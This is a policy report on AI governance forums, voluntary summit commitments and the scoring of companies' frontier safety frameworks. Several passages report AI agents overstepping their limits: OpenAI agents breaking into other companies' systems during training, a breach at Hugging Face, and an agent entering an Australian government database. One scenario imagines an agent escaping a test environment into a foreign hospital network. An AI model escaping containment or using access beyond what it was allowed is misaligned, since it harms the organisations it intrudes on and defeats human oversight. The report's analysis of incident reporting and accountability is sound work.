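The American government rejects a leading role for the UN but is willing to make narrow deals with China, its main rival. In Geneva its delegate, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. For wider cooperation the United States prefers groups it leads. The main one is Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Pax Silica added ten partners at its second summit in June 2026, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a separate statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

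China uses all three routes. It voted for the UN's Scientific Panel, created WAICO and negotiates directly with Washington. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in May that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together to improve governance. When it launched WAICO, China presented itself as a partner that would help other countries build their own capabilities, rather than as an exclusive club.

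The European Union's representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That puts the EU closer to the UN's approach than to Washington's. But the EU had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier and also takes part in the G7, so European governments evidently see no need to choose a single forum.

Developing countries have pressed in the UN for computing power, data and skills, and for more influence over the institutions themselves. CADE reports calls in Geneva for the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not just access to it. But these countries don't join smaller groups as a single bloc. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the American group Pax Silica in June, while other developing countries signed the WAICO treaty in July. El Salvador's ambassador was co-chairing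 the Global Dialogue within two weeks of her country joining Pax Silica. Belonging to several forums is a sensible hedge for a government that needs chips, training and investment.

### Everyone or a few?

The UN says the Dialogue exists so that governance reflects the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced". The argument is that rules are more legitimate when the people whose jobs, children and hospitals AI affects have some say in them, and that governments are more likely to carry out rules they helped write. There is also a practical argument that countries outside an agreement could become havens for developers avoiding its rules. Suppose 30 countries ban the release of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer in a 31st country could still publish one, and people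 in all 30 could download it.

Supporters of small groups reply that hardly any country could be a haven for building such a model, because training one takes an enormous number of advanced chips and very few companies make them. An agreement between the countries that control the chips and the leading developers would cover most of the danger, whatever the other 160 governments did. This argument is good for training but weaker for use, because once the parameters are public or stolen, running the model takes far less computing power than training it did.

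Small groups can also agree faster and in more detail. Suppose each government independently has a 98% chance of accepting a sentence. Two governments will both accept it 96% of the time, seven will all accept it 87% of the time, and all 193 UN members will accept it only 2% of the time. In practice, governments negotiate in blocs and few want to be the only one objecting, so the UN does much better than 2%. But it often reaches agreement by removing whatever anyone dislikes. Small meetings also suit confidential matters, such as an unfixed security flaw.

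Defenders of the UN can point out that most of the existing small groups leave out the United States or China, and both must be included if only a few states matter. China is outside the G7 and Pax Silica, and the United States is outside WAICO. The argument for a small group therefore supports direct talks between the two powers, or perhaps the G20. But even a good deal between the two could leave other countries exposed. For example, they might agree to warn each other about dangerous incidents without promising anything to the country where the damage occurs.

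The choice of forum should depend on whose behaviour a rule has to change. A rule on how a few companies train and test frontier models can start with the governments that have power over those companies. If any country could undermine a rule, all countries need to be involved from the start. Poor countries also need to be involved from the start if they have to do much of the work themselves.

### How the choice goes wrong

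Forums often duplicate each other. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva with participants from around 170 countries (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). A year later the General Assembly's "Global Dialogue on AI Governance" met in Geneva in the same week as two other UN technology conferences. Between 15 June and 25 July 2026, a diplomat following AI would have had to cover those three meetings as well as the G7, Pax Silica, China's AI conference and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings. The United States can send a different team to each, but a foreign ministry with two people working on technology has to skip most of them and may miss the one where other governments settle the wording.

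Rival blocs are a more serious problem. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that WAICO has no Western members and few African ones, and some worried that WAICO and Pax Silica were together reinforcing a division of the world into two camps. Countries may join a bloc for reasons that have little to do with its policies. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If states join mainly to secure supplies, a bloc's size is poor evidence that its members support its ideas about governance.

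Direct talks have a different weakness because they depend on how well the two governments are getting on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the détente.

Forums can also take on too much. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, ranging from a global framework for evaluating frontier models to guidelines for how governments use AI themselves. Any one of these could take years to negotiate, and the two Dialogues have at most four days of formal meetings between them. The Center also warned against "two days of scripted national statements". If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had read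 a three-minute statement, the statements would have taken more than eight hours.

### Matching two tasks to forums

**Notifying other states of a serious AI incident.** Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment in California and enters a hospital network in another country. The hospital's government needs to know within hours, and the warning should stay confidential until engineers fix the flaw the agent used. If the network is in China, the government might also mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina warns that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI system in this way.

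A forum that meets once a year can't send this warning in time. If the agent escaped on 5 May 2027, the day after the second Global Dialogue, the next session would be at least a year away, and the UN may not hold one. At Évian, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but China is not a G7 member. WAICO includes China but not the United States. The channel between Washington and Beijing is the best place to start, because most frontier developers answer to one of those two governments.

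Most of what the channel needs to work is not yet in place. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as a model an agreement under which the two countries' militaries meet regularly about safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that each country needs agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Without them, it argues, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". In a workable first version, each side would name an office that answers at any hour. An alert would be required whenever an AI system gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country, within a set time of discovery, such as 24 hours.

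None of this would help if the hospital were in Australia, where an OpenAI agent did get into a government database. The two powers could promise to warn any affected country, but that country needs an office to receive the warning. The UN is well placed to help with this slower work. It could keep a list of contacts for all 193 members and work on a shared definition of a serious incident. The consultations for New York are a good opportunity to propose both.

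**Funding skills and compute in poor countries.** A few months' delay matters less here than whether the recipients can use what the money buys, so they need a say in the decisions. That rules out direct talks between the United States and China as the main forum. The G7 includes several of the richest donors. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to take part in 2026, but guests don't control the agenda, and none of these five is on the UN's list of least developed countries.

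In July 2026 the US State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The maximum total, $150 million, is a twentieth of the $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General has proposed for a Global Fund for AI, and the money has a different purpose. The first project would speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports, which would do little for a university in Malawi that needs computing time and teachers. WAICO's stated aims are much closer to such needs. But participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw no clear commitments from it, and thought that China had so far built capacity abroad more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

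The UN is the best forum for a capacity-building fund, even though the Global Dialogue has no money to hand out. The recipients are all UN members, governments already rank capacity-building first, and a fund can begin without everyone's agreement. If the United States declines to contribute, other donors can go ahead, whereas an incident channel without the United States would miss many of the most important incidents. Governments could agree at the New York meeting in May 2027 on what the money is for and who decides how to spend it. The Geneva summit seven weeks later would then be a natural place to ask governments and companies for specific amounts.

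## Writing voluntary summit commitments

Governments and companies will probably make new promises at the Geneva summit in June 2027, and the wording will largely determine whether anyone can later tell if they kept them. Drafters can learn from the five main texts of the four earlier summits, all of them voluntary. Governments endorsed three and companies signed two.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main promise | Deadline | Reporting |
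|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Study frontier AI's risks together and develop national policies on them | None | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Set limits on severe risk and hold back models that exceed them | A published safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 | Public, with exceptions for sensitive information |
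| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Cooperate on wider access to AI, mostly by taking note of voluntary projects | None | None |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | 13 companies | Publish data on how people use AI; test AI in more languages | Usage data by the Geneva summit in June 2027 | Through existing schemes, such as the one under the G7's Hiroshima Process |

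### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments including the United States, China and India, but not Russia, agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Their promises are much weaker than this warning, and it would be hard for a government to break any of them. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and to support research, and they "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

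A smaller group, which did not include China, made a separate statement about testing models before release. The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Even this group only "recognised the importance" of working together. By April 2024, three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's testers the early access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

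The Seoul commitments are the most specific of the five texts. Nine of the original 16 companies were American. The others included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also had less than nine months to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and safeguards. More companies had joined by the Paris summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

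Governments adopted their own texts at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the leaders' declaration covered only ten countries and the EU, and not China, India or Brazil. But 27 nations agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text contains such thresholds.

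### Paris and New Delhi

France widened the agenda to the environment, human rights and inclusion. The Paris statement still calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but as one aim among many. Counts of its endorsers differ. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives 57 states in one place and 58 in another, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 61, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency said at the time that more countries could still sign, which probably explains part of the difference.

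The United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

The vocabulary of the summit declarations had changed by New Delhi. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The words "risk" and "frontier" don't appear in the New Delhi Declaration either, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Its seven themes are access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, governments "take note of" a project, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging it without necessarily supporting it.

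The 13 companies that signed the New Delhi commitments pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their systems and to improve the testing of AI across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) gives the next summit as the deadline for the usage figures and names 11 of the companies. Six are American, four are Indian, one is Canadian and none is Chinese. The announcement was loosely worded. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, introduces "two significant commitments" but reads out four, the last three of which are versions of the same one.

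### How many endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 88 to, in effect, 94. The Indian government announced 88 on 21 February 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explains that these were 86 countries and two international organisations. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026) lists 89 because it includes Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, making 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, adding only Colombia.

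Those 92 consist of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice, listing 92 countries plus both organisations. Another common figure, "89 countries and the EU", doesn't match any of the official lists.

### Why the United States refused Paris and endorsed New Delhi

The American government did not immediately explain why it refused to sign in Paris, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Singh and colleagues infer the reason from a speech there by Vice President JD Vance, who wanted the talks to turn to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. The declaration also contained much that a new administration, three weeks in office, was unlikely to accept. It tied AI to the UN's Sustainable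 Development Goals and to policy standards in line with international frameworks. Its priorities included more coordination in international governance and avoiding concentration in a market that American companies lead.

The New Delhi text avoids nearly all of this. It promises to respect national sovereignty, supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and favours policies that "enable innovation". It also encourages countries to adopt AI as widely as possible, which suits the US government because it wants them to adopt American AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight in his summit speech and offered American technology as the backbone of other countries' systems. The declaration creates no global governance, so Kratsios could reject such governance in the same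 week that his government endorsed the declaration. Washington also had a reason to please its host, since India joined Pax Silica on 20 February.

Britain's change of mind is harder to explain from the texts. It had found the Paris statement unclear on governance and weak on national security, and the New Delhi Declaration is weaker on both. On security, governments agree in the Declaration only that deepening their understanding "remains important". The British government may have cared more about staying close to Washington than its stated reasons suggested.

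### Dilution or inclusion?

Critics of the change think the summits gave up work that no other forum was doing. The UN already dealt with development, whereas the summits had brought both AI powers and the leading companies together to discuss dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome. Some policymakers felt the event was more like a trade fair.

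Singh and colleagues see the change as a correction. Governments with leading AI developers had set the earlier agenda, and most of the world has different questions, such as who controls the computing power and whether AI will reach people in remote places. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, and the number of least developed countries among them rose from one, Rwanda, to ten. India also kept a working group on safe and trusted AI, and the companies' language pledge is partly a safety measure, because a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Swahili.

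But including more countries did not require dropping the word "safety". Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the word throughout. The United States probably had more to do with the omission, having taken "safety" out of the name of its AI institute eight months earlier.

The summits lost their most specific commitments on safety without gaining equally specific ones on development, so developing countries also got little that they could hold anyone to. In the declaration, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable, but none promises an amount of compute or money. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it, and Nigeria was not one of them.

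### What the summits created besides text

Britain launched the first national AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, to test models and do research for the government. The United States, Singapore and other countries set up their own. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU laid the basis for a network of these institutes. Its members have since run joint tests of AI agents and of models in several languages. These tests help them find out whether different laboratories get the same results, but the network can't stop a company from releasing a model.

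These bodies have changed their names as their focus has changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The work has moved towards national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and away from bias and freedom of speech. This narrower idea of safety still includes some of the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley. The institutes and the yearly International AI Safety Report are probably the most useful things the summits have produced.

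The Paris summit produced a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. Its 91 partners include 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (French ecology ministry, 2025). The coalition is mainly a place to start joint projects. The International Energy Agency also announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use.

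The New Delhi summit's main measure for spreading AI is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to compute, data and models. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and organisations have endorsed the Charter, while the 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration only took note of it. The Charter doesn't supply any computing power, so its value depends on what its 25 endorsers do next.

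The Global AI Impact Commons is more concrete. It is an online collection of successful AI projects, each described in the same format with its results, partners and needs for staff, money and technology. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, and some African courts are now trying it. Singh and colleagues, who work at Carnegie India, which helped build the Commons, warn that it will become an unreliable archive without permanent staff and funding. They also suggest adding failed projects. A health ministry choosing software could learn as much from a neighbouring country's abandoned pilot as from another success.

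A separate Trusted AI Commons is meant to gather tools and benchmarks for testing AI. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that works through the OECD, planned to contribute to it, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs india summit 2026* (2026).

### Choices in drafting a pledge

A pledge needs to specify who is responsible for keeping it. The Bletchley Declaration says "All actors have a role to play", which assigns no one a task, whereas the Seoul text names 16 companies and lists what they "will" do. The verb matters as much as the actor. "Will publish" is stronger than "resolve to support", which is stronger than "encourage", and "take note of" commits signatories to nothing. Weak verbs are useful because they let governments with views as different as those of the United States and Iran endorse the same text. Drafters have to decide whether 92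 names under "take note of" are worth more than 16 under "will".

A threshold determines when the promise applies. At Seoul, each company kept the right to set its own thresholds. This made signing easier and lets companies fit the limits to their products, but a company can also set a limit so high that it never has to hold back a model. Shared thresholds would prevent this and make companies easier to compare, but governments would need expertise that most lack, and a fixed number could be out of date within a year.

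Investment figures are easy to misread when they cover different periods. Vaishnaw said in New Delhi that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in India within two years. The two largest pledges, $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani, together exceed that sum, but Reliance's covers seven years and Adani's runs to 2035. If both companies spend at a steady rate, they will have spent about $54 billion after two years. Without yearly targets, nobody can say that Reliance is late until 2033.

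A pledge should also list the evidence that its signatories will publish. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Some such exception is necessary, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But each company decides when the exception applies. A better pledge would list a few items that the company must always publish, such as the result for each threshold, and let it withhold the rest.

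None of the five texts sets a consequence for breaking a commitment. A summit host could still publish a list of who kept their promises, or decline to invite companies that didn't. But companies are less likely to sign if the consequences are serious, and a host that wants chief executives to attend is unlikely to bar them. A pledge to produce a specific document can still gain force later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, notes that legislation now uses such frameworks as a reference point.

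### Rewriting a Seoul clause

Under paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This is the strongest promise in any of the summit texts, but outsiders can check very little of it and may be unable to tell whether a company that has never held back a model has kept it. The company sets the thresholds, may revise them if it publicly explains the change, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. "Develop" covers training that nobody outside the company can see, and the clause applies only "in the extreme", which the text doesn't define.

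A version that outsiders could check might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the company will have an outside evaluator, which it names publicly, test the model and its safeguards against risk thresholds the company published at least 90 days earlier. If the evaluator finds that the model exceeds a threshold, the company will not release it. By the day of release, the company will publish the evaluator's finding for each threshold. If the company finds during training that a model exceeds a threshold, it will pause training until its safeguards bring the risk below that threshold, and it will tell its home government within seven days. The host of the next summit will publish a list of companies that missed any of these steps.

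Any journalist could check most of the pre-release steps, because the evaluator's name, the thresholds and the findings would be public. The sentence about training is harder to check, since the home government would depend on the company to report honestly. It is still worth including because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during training and testing, and a pledge about release alone would not have covered that incident.

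The new wording has drawbacks. Good evaluators are scarce, the 90-day rule could delay a safety improvement to the thresholds themselves, and some of the 20 companies would probably refuse to sign. The Seoul drafters let companies change their approach because the science of measuring these risks was still developing.

### Rewriting a New Delhi clause

Vaishnaw read out the first New Delhi pledge as "advancing understanding of real-world AI usage through anonymized and aggregated insights". *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) says companies may publish these insights directly or through international collaborations. Almost nothing except the deadline can be checked, because a blog post with a chart might count as "advancing understanding" and the pledge as announced doesn't specify which countries or uses the figures must cover.

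This matters most to small markets. Suppose 1% of a company's users are in Kenya, and 40% of their use is for education, compared with 10% everywhere else. The worldwide figure would be 10.3%, and Kenya's education ministry would learn nothing from it. A more useful pledge might read:

> By 1 June each year, starting in 2027, the company will publish the share of use that goes to each of 20 listed tasks, for every country where it has at least 100,000 monthly users. The figures will cover January to March of that year. The company will publish its method with the figures and leave out any task with fewer than 1,000 users in a country, to protect their privacy. The summit host will publish a list of companies that missed the deadline.

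The date falls three weeks before the Geneva summit, so delegates would have time to read the figures. Publishing shares of use instead of numbers of users would protect information about each company's market position. The minimum of 100,000 users would exclude some very small countries, but companies could combine their data into regional figures.

If companies in Geneva will accept only part of this, negotiators should keep the date and the list of what must be published, because these let outsiders see when a company fails to meet its commitment, even if the text sets no penalty.

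## Checking whether voluntary commitments are kept

A company can publish a safety policy without following it, and following it may not make its models any safer. Researchers who score AI pledges mostly measure whether a company published something, because that is what outsiders can see. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a company is open than that it kept its commitments.

### How to score a pledge

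In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They split eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, they asked whether a company's documents identified such a team and showed that it had enough resources or the authority to act.

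A scorer also has to decide what counts as evidence, preferably before looking at any company. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. This treats all companies alike, but a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The company may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring, which makes it easier to favour a company without meaning to.

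Next, two people score every question separately. In this study they agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. Even two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half of the final answers were "yes". Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. The whole team then discussed the disputed answers until it agreed.

The company should have a chance to reply, since it may have proof that outsiders missed. The Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to nine companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and five answered. A reply alone doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment. For example, the Index records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its safety framework, but the source is Anthropic's own answer. Finally, someone has to repeat the check, because companies change their policies. The Institute publishes its Index twice a year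 and kept 35 of the previous edition's indicators, so readers can compare the two editions.

The average score in the White House study was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be closer, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could be at most about 21%. Some companies may have scored zero because they were cautious about publishing security details that could help a thief.

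High scores can mislead too. The average score for watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, was 92%, but eight of the companies got full marks because they made no models that generate images or sound.

### Who published what they promised at Seoul

Counts differ on how many companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, although this promise should be easier to score because a company either published one or didn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories with a framework and six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are borderline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)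 counts eight companies that failed to publish, probably because it includes IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The summit didn't prompt all twelve, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the pledge, have published nothing similar, so the pledge may have influenced undecided companies.

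In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, giving more credit for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. None of the twelve scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

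Scorers who measure different things rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because it counted only what the frameworks promised. Another project, AI Lab Watch, also counted safety research and other practices, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Conflicts of interest can also affect scores. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it then ranked third. SaferAI disclosed its role, so readers can discount that score.

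### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index covers much more than published frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades measure how safe the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek got an F, for example, but it can't have broken the Seoul commitments because it never signed them. The indicators also include answering the Institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both.

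The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. The experts objected especially to clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

### When a company weakens its framework

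Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety framework is the most disputed case. The company had earlier committed to pausing unilaterally, but in version 3.0 it committed only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. One of the Index's experts wrote that this change "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic published a long explanation of why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. It has also said that it would support a pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped on terms that outsiders could verify. One reason for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

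Anthropic explained this central change publicly, which met the Seoul condition for revising its approach. But the new version is hard to reconcile with the promise companies made at Seoul to hold back a model that exceeds their thresholds, because that promise has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's framework still earned the highest grade of the nine companies, partly for its provisions on outside review.

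xAI's conduct is harder to defend. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's capabilities and test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded thresholds in the draft framework of February 2025. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it issued in August. The company could argue that the draft was never binding, but it has published no account of this or any later revision.

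Such revisions are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, which are not counted in those changes, so a framework can get longer even as its existing commitments are weakened. Where a company published some account of its changes, readers could not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments from it, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

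One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, was an AI system that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The next version of the threshold replaced those dates with "historical rates" and removed the figure, though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

### Scoring three companies on one promise

Zhu's comparisons of the companies' own texts are enough to score OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI on the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly. A scorer could take the revision in which each company made the most changes and give the company one point for publishing any account of it. The company would get a second point if the account told readers, for at least half of the important changes, which commitment changed and whether it became stronger or weaker.

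| | OpenAI | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Beta to version 2 | Version 1 to 2026 version | December 2025 to June 2026 |
| Changes that matter | 42 | 21 | 44 |
| Clearly identified | 18 (43%) | 3 (14%) | 0 |
| Partly identified | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Not identified | 10 | 13 | 44 |
| Score | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

OpenAI listed twelve changes but did not mention that a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" had been reduced to an optional clause on outside evaluation. Microsoft listed six changes, and xAI listed none.

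A more generous scorer might also count changes that a company partly identified, for example by writing that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive without listing which ones. OpenAI would then have identified 32 of 42 changes (76%) and would get full marks, while Microsoft would reach only 38% and stay at one point. Because OpenAI's score depends on whether partly identified changes count, scorers should publish their definitions along with their results.

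The counts are approximate. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the first round of classification, and Zhu checked and revised it. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they agreed with Zhu 76% of the time on whether an account identified a change clearly, partly or not at all. No other person has repeated the work. No plausible reclassification would improve xAI's result, because xAI published no account.

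### Publishing a policy, following it and reducing risk

All of the studies measure well what companies publish, but they only sometimes measure whether companies follow their policies, usually when a failure is visible from outside, like Grok 4's missing model card. To check the rest, an auditor would need a company's internal test results and the dates of its decisions. The Index's experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

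A company can score well even when its practices are poor. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had already begun the misbehaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the experts could not have known this.

Measuring whether frameworks reduce risk is even harder, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and good frameworks would halve it. The chance of getting through ten years safely would then be about 95% with the frameworks, compared with about 90% without them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the frameworks had worked. Researchers can learn more from near misses and from direct tests of safeguards, but both depend on access or on honest reporting.

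### Do governments keep their own promises?

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments since 1996. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), its latest full assessment, covers 20 selected commitments of the 148 that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group invites corrections and can change a score if someone sends new evidence.

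The average was 80%, but the conversion to percentages makes governments' records look better than they are. A government that had only started work on every promise would score 0, which converts to 50%. On the commitment to help smaller businesses adopt AI, six members got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0. The average of 0.75 converts to 88%. The group gave the same score for a promise to use AI in energy systems.

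Neither promise concerns the safety of frontier AI, so these results can't show whether governments would keep a promise to test models or hold companies to their thresholds. Scott's *G7 France* puts average compliance over a longer period at 74% for 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing, slightly below the 78% for G7 commitments in general.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

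The G7 also has a scheme for companies to report on themselves. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer standard questions based on the code's 11 actions, on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the first round produced 25 reports, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported, but Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index have not.

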